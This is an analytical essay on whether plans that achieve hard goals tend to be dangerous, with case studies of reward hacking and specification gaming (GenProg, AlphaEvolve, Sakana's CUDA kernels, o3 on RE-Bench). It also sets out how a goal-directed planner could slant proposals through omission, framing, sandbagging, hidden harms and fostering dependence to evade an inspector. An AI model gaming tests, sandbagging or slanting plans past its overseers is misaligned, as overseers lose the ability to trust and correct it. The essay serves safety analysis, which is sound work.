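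Instrumental convergence is the claim that most goals would give an AI reasons for similar actions, such as seeking power. Turner distinguishes this from "success-conditioned convergence", his name for the claim that most plans which achieve a particular hard goal involve dangerous behaviour. Bensinger's argument is about plans rather than goals, so a theorem about shuffling an agent's rewards does not directly support it.

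Any claim about "most plans" also assumes a way of choosing plans. Bensinger chooses them at random with a bias towards short ones. Turner notes that giving every plan the same chance would be an assumption too. An AI averse to lying would choose a different plan from an AI that hated people.

The world does limit the choice. Turner imagines standing in a hallway with a one-way door at each end, one leading to apples and the other to bananas. He has only a few minutes, so he can't eat both, whatever he wants or however he thinks, but the hallway doesn't determine which fruit he eats.

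To apply this to plans, Turner writes down the kind of planner that he thinks the argument implicitly assumes:

f_pure-success(Plans) = the plan in Plans with the highest probability of success

He compares it with f_safe-success, whose plans must satisfy a safety constraint that he assumes is correct. This planner never returns a dangerous plan, but it may succeed less often. The alignment tax is the difference between the two planners' chances of success. If the best plan overall has a 90% chance of curing a disease and the best safe plan has a 60% chance, the tax is 30 percentage points.

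When no safe plan can succeed, the danger comes from the task. Turner's example is the goal of torturing everyone forever. When a safe plan works as well as any other, the danger comes entirely from how the planner chooses. Most tasks fall between these cases: a safe plan can succeed, but it works less well than the best dangerous one. The size of that gap depends on the world, but the planner's design determines whether it accepts the less effective plan to stay safe. For example, an honest AI with an imperfect safety filter might reject a dangerous plan with a high chance of success and keep looking.

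Turner's reply does not imply that only a planner with its own goals can be dangerous. His definition of psychology also covers an indifferent search, such as the pure-success planner, because such a search has a scoring rule and an order in which it considers plans.

Turner allows that strong optimisation for success might by default produce planners that choose dangerous plans, largely because so many of the available plans are unsafe. This weaker conjecture keeps most of Bensinger's worry but is a claim about what a particular kind of training produces.

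A reader thought the original argument might still be a good first explanation, and compared it to a prediction about two equal gas containers joined by an open sliding door. In almost every arrangement of the particles, about half are on each side, so anyone who closes the door will fail to trap more than 55% of them on one side. A device could in principle trap that many by tracking the particles and moving the door very quickly, but this hardly affects the prediction. It might be equally reasonable to say that an AI's attempt at brain emulation would kill people because most programs that achieve brain emulation would.

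The reader took no firm position on whether the cases are alike. Turner replied that it would still be wrong to blame the programs rather than the way people generate them. The analogy also leaves out that counting arrangements gives the right odds for gas because the particles move and collide until they are spread almost evenly. Developers would have to show that a trained planner mixes its plans as thoroughly before they could learn much about it from a count of plans.

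### A worked example in bits

Suppose exactly two plans would achieve a goal, one safe and one unsafe. A length-weighted sampler gives a plan of L bits a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the plan's probability. If the unsafe plan is 10 bits shorter, a difference of little more than one character of ordinary computer text, the sampler is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely to pick it as the safe one.

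If we keep the same goal and the same two plans but replace the sampler with a generator trained on human plans, the odds of the safe plan rise by 15 bits, a factor of 2¹⁵, or 32,768. Dividing this by 1,024 gives odds of 32 to 1 in favour of the safe plan.

| How the choice works | Odds |
|---|---|
| Length-weighted, with the unsafe plan 10 bits shorter | 1,024 to 1 for the unsafe plan |
| The generator favours the safe plan by a further 15 bits | 32 to 1 for the safe plan |
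| The same generator, with 1,000 such unsafe plans for each safe one | about 31 to 1 for an unsafe plan |

The last row shows why Wentworth's claim about the number of unfriendly plans still matters. Even if a generator is much more likely to return any given safe plan than any given unsafe one, it will return an unsafe plan most of the time if unsafe plans outnumber safe ones by enough.

The choice also depends on how the search selects among the drafts. In the earlier example of the trained generator with one plan of each kind, the unsafe plan might succeed 90% of the time and the safe plan 60%. If the search draws plans at random and keeps only those that would succeed, the odds of the unsafe plan rise by a factor of 1.5, or about 0.6 bits, and still favour the safe plan by about 21 to 1. If the search instead compares both plans and takes the one more likely to succeed, it will choose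 the unsafe plan every time, and the generator's 15 bits make no difference.

A reader of Bensinger's essay raised a third case, in which the search takes the first plan that seems good enough. If a 50% chance of success were enough, this search would usually return the safe plan, because the generator produces it 32 times as often. The reader also questioned whether unsafe plans would really be shorter, since a complete plan for taking over the world might need many steps that a simpler solution could leave out. Unsafe plans may have more variants that work, but the search would find them more often only if this outweighed their extra length. The suggestion about running a program is one answer, since a takeover plan could be short if another AI worked out the details.

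### How close a trained planner is to a random draw

The 15 bits are invented, and much of the disagreement is about whether a real planner would have anything like them. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares the case for near-certain disaster to a creationist argument. Creationists calculate that working proteins are too rare for evolution to find by chance. But evolution modifies proteins that already work. The proteins for seeing red and green, for example, are about 96% alike. Gyges thinks AI developers also start their search from what already exists, such as human data and earlier systems. The essay is mainly about possible minds, but the same reasoning applies to plans, since a language model's drafts start from what people have written.

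This is a strong objection to treating an actual planner as a length-weighted sampler, but it is less reassuring when the planner is asked for something no human has planned. Gyges does not claim that AI is inherently safe, and accepts that things could go very wrong if researchers badly misjudge how large a step they have taken.

Another critic, Quintin Pope, pointed out that any training process is a random draw under some choice of odds, so Bensinger needs to specify the odds and explain how they differ from those in human learning. A reader replied that the odds only need to differ, because an arbitrary process is unlikely to produce the same kinds of plans as people do. Pope countered that people also differ in how they learn without all becoming enemies, and that training on human data makes a network's habits at least somewhat more human.

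Thorstad offers a small piece of evidence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligent system that must cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours to test treatments. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, which he notes was far from the best language model available, what it would do as a superintelligent computer with that sole aim. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours, it rejected the idea, citing the harm.

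The answer suggests that GPT-4o's drafts are not much like a length-weighted draw. But Thorstad's second question drew attention to the harm, and he did not search thousands of the model's plans for the one most likely to work. The conversation is therefore some evidence about the plans GPT-4o produces without such a search, but very little evidence about the plans that strong selection for success would pick out.

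Bensinger expects AI planning to stop resembling human planning as systems become more capable. A system can imitate humans well without being human, just as it can model clouds without being a cloud, and novel scientific work would take it beyond its training examples. One reader proposed asking the AI to predict how a human would achieve the goal, since the plans a human would use are very different from the full set of plans that would work. This looks promising for goals that people could reach with more time or money. If no human could reach the goal, the AI would have to guess what a far more capable person would do, and the human examples would help less.

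Even after we specify how plans are chosen, Bensinger's argument gives a good reason not to carry out a plan merely because it would work, including when the search has no goals of its own. But the argument does not show that most of the plans an actual AI proposes for a hard goal would be dangerous. That depends on which plans the AI tends to generate, how many of the unsafe ones would work, and how strongly the search favours success over everything else.

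## What automated search has found in practice

The plans in the last section are imaginary, but engineers have used automated search for decades. They wrote the search criteria, so they can usually work out afterwards why a search returned something they didn't want.

### Digital evolution

An evolutionary algorithm copies candidate solutions, makes random changes to the copies and keeps those that do best on a stated score, called the fitness function. This process, repeated over many generations, is a clear case of indifferent search. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked researchers for first-hand accounts of surprising results and published 32 of them in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*.

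GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving them. In some experiments, the fitness function compared each program's output with the correct output, which was stored in text files. After several generations, many programs had perfect scores, but the researchers read them and found they were still broken. One program had deleted the files containing the correct output, which caused the test to give full marks to that program and all the others. It deleted the files while it was being tested, so scoring a candidate can do damage before any selector sees it.

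In 1997 Robert Feldt used evolution to design software for stopping aircraft landing on a carrier. The software controlled the pressure on two drums attached to the cable that catches the plane, and the score rewarded a smooth stop with little stress on the plane and pilot. Feldt expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. Suspicious, he checked the algorithm, found no fault, and then examined the physics simulation. Some solutions applied a force so large that its value no longer fit in the computer's memory and rolled over to zero. The simulation then recorded no stress, although on a real carrier that software could have killed the pilot.

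Charles Ofria wanted to stop self-copying digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. He measured each new mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and eliminated any mutant that was faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while, then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the surviving organisms stopped copying themselves when they received those inputs. He made the inputs match those of the normal environment. Organisms then survived by only sometimes performing the tasks that sped up their copying, which gave them a chance of passing the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates down each line of descent.

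Ofria's test removed the fast organisms it could detect and left the ones it could not, much as the Regret Button left only the explosions in which the owner could not press it. The remaining organisms looked deceptive even though they did not know they were being tested. Behaviour that disappears during a test is therefore not enough to show that a planner has goals of its own.

We can't estimate how often such things happen from these anecdotes, because the editors chose them from 90 submissions for being striking, and researchers have little reason to report searches that went as expected. Lehman and colleagues do think a gap between the intended goal and the actual score is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises people. The harm was mostly lost time, because the experiments ran on computers and somebody looked at the results before using them.

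### AlphaEvolve's verifiers

Recent systems use a language model to make the changes instead of making them at random. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, the model rewrites some of the better programs found so far, and an evaluator, usually written by the user, runs and scores each new program. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports results on 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solutions in most cases and improved on them in several.

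They mostly used a mode in which each program is itself a search procedure. The program has a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to find the best mathematical object it can, and it receives that object's score. So one call to the language model can lead to a search through millions of candidates. This is far stronger selection than choosing among a few drafts, and it gives the search many more chances to find a fault in the evaluator.

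Georgiev and colleagues observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the set-up instead of solving the problem. Some loopholes arose because the evaluator checked only finitely many points for a condition that should hold everywhere. For example, if a problem requires a function that never goes below zero, an evaluator that tests a thousand points will accept a function that is negative only between them. Another source was an evaluator that relied on answers from a cheap, unreliable language model.

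Mathematicians can check a result without relying on the original score. For one family of geometric constructions, the researchers asked a second AI system to derive a formula for the size of each construction, then compared the formula with sizes they had computed. In one instance, a third system turned the proof into a form that a computer could verify step by step. In harder cases, the researchers checked the proofs by hand. An exploit that passed all these checks would leave a false claim in a mathematics paper. People who receive a business or cost-cutting plan rarely have a comparable way to check it before carrying it out.

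### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that writes faster kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. According to *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), several language models proposed four kernels at a time. The system timed each kernel and checked whether its results matched those of a reference version in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. It then showed the models up to five correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, and asked for better ones. The search therefore selected for speed among kernels that passed the correctness test.

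Sakana tried the system on the 250 tasks of KernelBench, a public benchmark. It reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's on 186 of them, with a median speedup of 1.52 times among those, and speedups of 50 times or more for some operations. An outside user on Twitter then helped test the kernels and noticed a problem. The system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

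According to the company's report, this happened in "a small percentage of cases". After outside analysts had failed to verify the claimed speedups, the company issued a public statement that referred to "a number of cases", which the technology site Hackster quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025).

*KernelBench v0.1*, by Stanford Scaling Intelligence, the research group behind the benchmark, describes a related exploit. A kernel that does nothing passes the correctness test because the evaluation code reads the result from memory that still holds the correct answer. No kernel can run faster than one that does nothing, so a search for speed will favour such a kernel whenever it passes the test, even if the first one was an accident.

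Sakana's researchers later measured how much flaws in the benchmark could inflate their results. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, ran a newer version of the system on 200 of the tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13 times. Some of the kernels that exploited loopholes had appeared to run 50 to 120 times faster. When the researchers excluded the tasks with exploitable flaws, the average speedup fell to 1.49 times, which shows that the search had still done useful work. This is better evidence than a collection of anecdotes because it compares the same system's results with and without the flawed tasks.

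### Checking the highest scores first

A year later, kernels from Sakana's archive of about 30,000 still had to be reviewed before they could be used as a comparison, because a kernel that exploits the test can easily beat a genuine improvement. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares its own kernels with the archive's on 59 problems. For each problem, the researchers reviewed the fastest kernel that the archive listed as correct. If it gamed the test or merely called PyTorch's own operations, they rejected it and reviewed the next fastest, continuing until they accepted one or ran out.

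*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* covers thousands of runs in which three advanced models tried to improve kernels and other algorithms. Reward hacking means raising a score without achieving what the score was supposed to measure. The researchers evaluate the code on a separate set of realistic tasks to detect when a better score does not reflect better code.

The AI company Poolside noticed an exploit in a similar way while training a coding model by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earns a high score. Over one weekend, the model's result on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming ability, jumped by 20% to about 64%. This would have put it at the top of the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models, according to Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*. Its results on other benchmarks had not improved in the same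 way, so the team suspected an exploit, found it and fixed it. In another exploit that Poolside describes, a model searched the web for the reference solutions.

The criteria in all these cases were narrow, which limited the harm. The searches returned programs or mathematical objects, and people could often run them again under different conditions. A hospital that follows a plan to close its dialysis unit cannot repeat the closure to check the plan's forecast. Exploits in such plans could do more damage and be harder to notice, but the coding cases do not show how common they would be.

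### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection is a simpler method that lets researchers measure what happens as selection gets stronger. A language model acts as the generator and produces n answers to the same question. A reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, supplies the criterion. It scores each answer, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one.

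The usual measure of how far this moves the answers from the base distribution is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. It is the average, over the answers that the search keeps, of the logarithm of how much more likely selection has made each one. For best-of-n it is:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The logarithm is natural, so the result is in nats, each about 1.44 bits. To derive the formula, let u be the fraction of the base distribution that scores below a given answer. The best of n answers is n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely to fall at u as a single draw. The logarithm of this factor is log n + (n − 1) log u. Log u averages −1/n over best-of-n answers, so the average of the whole expression is log n − (n − 1)/n.

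| Answers drawn | Rank-based strength, log₂ n | KL in nats | KL in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 bits | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 3.3 bits | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 bits | 5.9 | 8.5 |
| 60,000 | 15.9 bits | 10.0 | 14.4 |

The second column uses the measure of selection strength from the start of the report. KL is lower by at most one nat, because the best of n draws does not always fall in the top 1/n of the base distribution.

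### The rise and fall of true quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how answer quality changes as n, the number of candidate answers, grows. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, used those to select answers, and then scored the selected answers with the gold model.

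The gold score first rose and then fell, even though the smaller models' scores kept going up. For best-of-n, a simple formula fitted the results well:

R = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

R is the improvement in the gold score over an unselected answer. The constant α controls how quickly quality rises at first, and β controls how strongly further selection reduces the gain. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000.

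By this formula, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that d, which is four times the KL. If the peak is at about 2 nats, which corresponds to drawing about 20 answers, the gain would be gone at about 8 nats, or roughly 8,000 answers. The answer picked from 8,000 would then be worse than the one picked from 20, despite having a higher score.

Ordinary random error in the scores would not produce this fall in the gold score. Suppose that each score is the true quality plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed. Each extra point of score then raises the expected true quality by a fraction of a point, equal to the variance of the true quality divided by the variance of the score. If quality and noise vary equally, an answer that scores two points above average is on average only one point better than average. The winner is less good than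 its score suggests, but its expected quality still rises with its score. Since the gold score fell, either the noise did not follow this pattern or something else went wrong. For example, strong selection may find unusual answers that the reward model badly misjudges.

KL is also an imperfect guide to risk. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed much more KL than best-of-n to reach the same quality, so KL distances are not comparable between the two methods. Some changes to a model's answers increase the distance without affecting quality, and a small, well-aimed change could greatly alter its behaviour.

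### How much selection the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on more comparisons gave better results, but they could not describe the relationship as neatly as they could for model size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose a rule for it. In their mathematical model, the true quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The average improvement over an unselected answer can then be no more than:

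σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the limit on KL, M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The improvement is therefore capped by either the amount of selection or the amount of data, whichever sets the lower limit. The M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and, in this model, give no information about any others. Once a search has made the best use of that information, strengthening it brings no further improvement.

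More data raises the second ceiling very slowly. If p is 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 37%. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the limit on KL should grow roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A looser limit risks over-optimising, which is one argument for deliberately weakening the selection.

They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller reward models trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they drew up to 8,192 answers per question and recorded the highest average gold score across all values of n. For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak score, a curve based on log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained only 57%. The two curves fit almost equally well, though statistical tests on the larger reward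 models favoured the square root. The evidence that extra data brings sharply diminishing returns is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

Both studies used another AI model in place of human judgement, and the worst outcome was a poor answer to a question. Aouad and colleagues also discuss a theoretical model by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in which an agent that selects strongly among a large range of outcomes very probably brings about a catastrophic one. That result depends on the model's assumptions, and nobody has observed it in experiments like these two studies.

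### Are the language models indifferent?

The mutations in Feldt's experiment were random, so his exploits can only have come from selection. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about software tests and may recognise when it is taking one. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for detecting reward hacking, found explicit reward hacking by two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. It also found what its creators call misaligned behaviour in both, and in Google's Gemini CLI.

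The evaluation organisation METR reported similar behaviour in research engineering tasks. According to *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, some models, especially OpenAI's o3, often exploited the evaluation environment instead of doing the intended work. The most exploitable task was to make a training script run faster, much like the CUDA Engineer's task.

An exploit could have entered Sakana's results in at least two ways, and the kernel could be identical in both. A language model might have written a faulty kernel by accident, which the search then kept because it was fast and passed the test. Or the model might have noticed the weakness in the test and written a kernel to exploit it.

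The drafts from before any selection would help to separate these explanations. If exploits are very rare in those drafts and common among the winners, the search is mainly responsible. If they are already common in the first drafts, the model tends to produce them without the search, perhaps because earlier training rewarded it for passing tests by any means. Even then, the model might only have a habit of getting high scores on whatever test it is given, rather than choosing its proposals to serve some further goal, such as staying in use or gaining control of a hospital.

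## How a planner with its own goals slants its proposals

If a kernel exploits a test, somebody can find the fault by checking the kernel more carefully. A planner with its own goals may be able to propose plans with no such fault. Most requests can be met by many plans, and the planner can choose among them to serve its own goals.

Suppose a million different plans would each cut the hospital's costs by 20%. Picking one of them takes about 20 bits of selection, and none of those bits can come from the cost target, because every plan meets it. If the planner shows the finance director eight plans, the director's choice accounts for 3 bits, and the planner's choice of which eight to show accounts for the other 17.

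### Five forms of slant

The planner in the hospital example slanted its proposal in the simplest way, by choosing among adequate plans. Its plan to move the hospital onto software that only the planner could run saved money, and nothing in the plan had to be false.

A planner can also leave options out. The director might compare three plans fairly and pick the best, without knowing of a fourth that would save as much and keep the clerks. Leaving out a fact about a plan can have the same effect. The director might approve the new software only because the planner didn't mention that going back to the old system would take a year.

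Ordering and framing affect how the director reads the options that do appear. Without misstating any figure, the planner might put its favourite first, give that plan's savings over ten years but the others' savings per month, and go into detail only about the others' risks.

A planner can also withhold effort. If the director asks for a version that keeps the manual rotas, the planner might search for a few seconds and truthfully report that it found nothing. The director couldn't easily tell what a longer search would have found. Researchers call it "sandbagging" when a model deliberately performs below its ability.

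The most dangerous form is a hidden harm, a step whose damage the selector will not recognise. For example, the contract for the new software might let the supplier delete the old rota records after 90 days. A planner with its own goals would include that clause because it harms the hospital.

A plan can meet the criterion even if the planner's choice of it was slanted, and a planner with no slant might have proposed the same plan. Suppose the planner handles ten requests, and for each there are two equally good plans, one of which makes the hospital more dependent on it. If the planner picked that one every time, a director who reviewed the ten plans separately would find nothing wrong, but someone who looked at them together would have good reason to be suspicious, because tossing a coin for each choice would produce that result only once in 1,024 times. Real options are rarely so evenly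 matched, however, and the planner could give a plausible reason for each choice.

Researchers look for slant by asking a model the same question many times and changing one detail that should not affect the answer. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) did this with current language models in *Value Leakage*. They note that the method measures bias across a set of answers but cannot show whether any particular answer was biased.

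### A million plans that meet the criterion

Suppose that 100,000 of the million plans are harmful in some way that the criterion does not measure, and the other 900,000 are sound. An inspector passes every sound plan and misses 1% of the harmful ones, which leaves 901,000 plans, 1,000 of them harmful. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how much the risk of ending up with a harmful plan depends on how somebody chooses among the remaining plans.

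If the director picks a survivor at random, the chance of harm is 1,000 in 901,000, or about 0.11%. Without the inspection it would have been 10%, so the inspector has made harm about 90 times less likely.

An indifferent search might instead rank the survivors by how much they save and return one of the top 100 at random. Cutting a service or skipping maintenance can save a lot of money, so the harms that the inspector misses may also increase a plan's savings. If savings had nothing to do with harm, the top 100 plans would probably all be sound. But suppose that 60 of them are harmful. The search then returns a harmful plan 60% of the time, although the inspector still misses only one harmful plan in 100.

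A hostile planner wants the harm to happen. If it knows which harmful plans the inspector misses, it can propose one of those 1,000 and succeed every time. It doesn't have to be a stronger optimiser than the search, since finding one of 1,000 plans among a million takes about 10 bits of selection, while the search needs about 13 to reach the top 100 of 901,000. Its advantage is knowing what the inspector will miss. If it had to guess, the inspector would catch it 99 times in 100, and the director would soon have a reason to stop using the planner.

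A better inspector also affects the cases differently. The last column of the table is for a hypothetical inspector that misses only 0.1% of harmful plans, even among those with high scores.

| How the plan is chosen | Chance of harm if inspection misses 1% | Chance of harm if inspection misses 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the survivors | 0.11% | 0.011% |
| At random from the 100 highest-scoring survivors | 60% | 6% to 13% |
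| By a hostile planner that knows what inspection misses | 100% | 100% |

The middle row gives a range because six of the original 60 harmful plans would remain, and the plans that moved up to replace the others might include a few more. The hostile planner still succeeds every time, because 100 harmful plans would pass inspection and it needs only one. Better inspection stops such a planner only if it removes every harmful plan the planner could find, or if the planner no longer knows what the inspector will miss.

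A planner that only wants to stay in use has an even easier task. Suppose 50,000 of the 900,000 sound plans would leave the hospital dependent on the planner, and the inspector does not count dependence as a harm. The planner can propose one of these plans every time, and even a perfect inspector would pass it. To prevent this, the hospital would first have to decide that dependence matters and tell the inspector to look for it.

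### Three forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people rely on it to control something. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides the law into four forms, three of which correspond roughly to the three ways of choosing a plan. The paper uses G for the true goal and M for the metric that stands in for it. A "regulator", whose role is much like that of the hospital's inspector, accepts whatever scores above a threshold on M.

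Regressional Goodhart comes from random error in the metric, as in the earlier example of noisy scores:

M = G + noise

G is therefore usually lower than a high M suggests. The random survivor is an example. Passing inspection is good evidence that a plan is sound, but some plans pass because the inspector made mistakes. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that it is the easiest form to handle, since anyone who knows how noisy a metric is can discount high scores accordingly.

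In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes M into a range where it no longer has the same relationship to G. Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model has a boundary, a, at which the relationship changes:

G = M + x if M ≤ a, and G = M + y if M > a

They give the example of an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Readings taken on ordinary days would not reveal the error. In the hospital example, somebody who tested the inspector on ordinary plans would find that about one in 900 of the plans it passed was harmful, and would not learn that the figure was 60 in 100 at the top of the list. *Embedded Agency* similarly argues that this form is harder to anticipate because the behaviour changes sharply as the system is scaled up.

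The highest-scoring plans can also be bad without any such boundary. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same model, in which the score M is the goal G plus an error. When the error is normally distributed, the effect is weak. When the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, very large errors are common enough that M and G become negatively correlated among the highest values of M, so a higher score there indicates a worse plan.

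Adversarial Goodhart needs a second party with different goals, who knows how the regulator will select. Manheim and Garrabrant describe it with two metrics:

M_R = G_R + X

M_A = G_A × X

The regulator selects for M_R, its goal plus an error X. The agent selects first, using M_A, its own goal multiplied by the regulator's error.

Let X be positive when the inspector overrates a plan and negative when the inspector underrates it. Because the product of two numbers with the same sign is positive, the agent proposes plans that help it and that the inspector overrates, along with plans that hurt it and that the inspector underrates. On average, these proposals need not favour the agent. But the inspector tends to accept plans with a high X, which removes most of the plans that would hurt the agent and keeps those that help it. The slant therefore comes from the inspector's own choice, and someone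 who checked only what the agent proposed, and not what the inspector accepted, could miss it.

The remaining form, causal Goodhart, arises when the regulator's intervention changes the relationship between M and G. For example, a teacher who simply raises students' marks does not teach them anything.

Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial Goodhart to affect their 2022 measurements of answer quality, because they thought their models were not powerful enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately. They warned that more capable systems might do so, and that their formulas could then stop working. The formulas were fitted to cases in which nothing was working against the score, so an amount of selection they indicate is safe might not be safe when something is.

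### Slant that experimenters and operators put there

Researchers often create slant on purpose to study whether people can detect it. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to have a hidden objective and tested whether auditors could find it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) adapted some of that study's methods and applied them to a much larger set of models.

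Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a publicly available language model, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as promoting itself, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a particular country. They trained some copies on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained each copy, by one of two methods, not to admit to the behaviour. The combinations produced 56 models.

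The auditor, a language model called Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0% by having another model write many varied passages for the audited model to continue. Tools for reading a model's internal activity helped less, and mainly on models that had learned from documents and had received the milder training against confession.

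The auditor reliably found behaviours such as flattery and self-promotion, because they appeared in everyday replies. This suggests that a planner that promotes itself in every plan would be easier to catch than one whose slant appears only when a particular subject comes up. A stronger auditor with more time might do better than Haiku. But the researchers knew that each model had something to find, and an auditor of a real planner would not know that.

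To test whether slanted suggestions change what people think, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to write a short post on whether social media is good for society (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023). A control group wrote alone. The other two groups had an assistant, built on the language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their sentences. Hidden instructions made it argue for social media in one of these groups and against it in the other.

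People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, according to judges who rated their sentences. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Convenience explains only part of this, since participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the task shifted noticeably.

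The effect also appeared in a survey afterwards, where 45% of the group with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The shift was about a fifth of a standard deviation in each direction, which is small but clear in a sample of this size. Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who agreed with the assistant said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. The researchers chose a strong slant to find out what was possible, so a milder one would probably have less effect.

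*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a 2026 successor study led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, reports two experiments with 2,582 participants in total. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for people with criminal convictions, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. The biased suggestions had a stronger effect than prewritten arguments, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. Warning participants about the bias before they wrote, or telling them about it afterwards, did not reduce the shift. Williams-Ceci told Neuroscience News, in *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, that this surprised the team because such warnings do help against misinformation.

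*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. People writing with an opinionated assistant spent less time recalling their own ideas and more time judging and developing the assistant's. A director who receives a list of plans is in a similar position, and may judge every plan on the list carefully but never think of one that is missing.

Suggestions have limited influence, though. According to *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), findings are mixed on whether an assistant's bias carries over into people's writing. It cites an experiment by Baumler and Daumé in which people kept writing stereotyped stories even when the assistant suggested words that went against the stereotypes. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. When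 the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer about 33% of the time. That is a strong influence for a system they knew little about, but they usually kept their own answer.

Companies that deploy a model can also slant its output to earn money. *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that instructing a language model to work advertisements into its answers lowered its performance on certain benchmarks by only about 2%. Ordinary ability tests would therefore be a poor way to detect such a slant.

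*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested sponsored recommendations in twelve language models and found that adding about 30 tokens (words or parts of words) to the user's request removed the slant toward sponsored products in every model. This remedy did not apply when the sponsored product was itself harmful. It helps users of current models when the slant comes from an operator's instructions, because the model can follow the user's instruction instead. We can't assume that it would work as well against a planner whose own goal was to get the user to choose the sponsored product.

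In all these experiments, somebody decided beforehand what the slant should be. They are good evidence that a slanted planner could influence people and escape notice, but they don't show whether ordinary training produces one.

### Slant that arose in training

The evidence for slant that nobody intended is more recent and less clear. Several studies show that ordinary models favour some options for reasons that have little to do with the request. Fewer show a model changing its answer because of the effects the answer will have, and none of the studies below shows a model choosing plans to keep itself in use or gain control.

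Some of these preferences may just be habits picked up from text. *IssueBench* (2025) used millions of realistic writing requests and found that leading models consistently favoured certain positions on political issues. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), models that recommended products almost always chose a well-known brand when the products were otherwise identical. The preference disappeared as soon as the products differed in quality. A planner choosing among adequate plans would show its preferences in the same way, and a test that always included one clearly better product would have missed this brand preference. But a model can prefer a famous brand because it has read many favourable reviews, without having any goal that the brand's success would serve.

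The same may be true of models that write code. *The Invisible Hand* (2025) reports that they favour certain companies' online services, and sometimes replace the service in a user's existing code with one the user did not ask for. Such a change is more troubling than a recommendation, because the user may never notice that there was a choice.

Other studies have tested whether models favour their own answers when acting as judges. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) describes earlier work by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, who found that leading models could recognise their own writing and preferred it, and that models better at recognising it showed more bias. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) examined models that handle images as well as text, and found that all of them preferred their own answers to some degree, though the preference was relatively weak in OpenAI's GPT-4o.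 It also found signs that Qwen models favoured one another.

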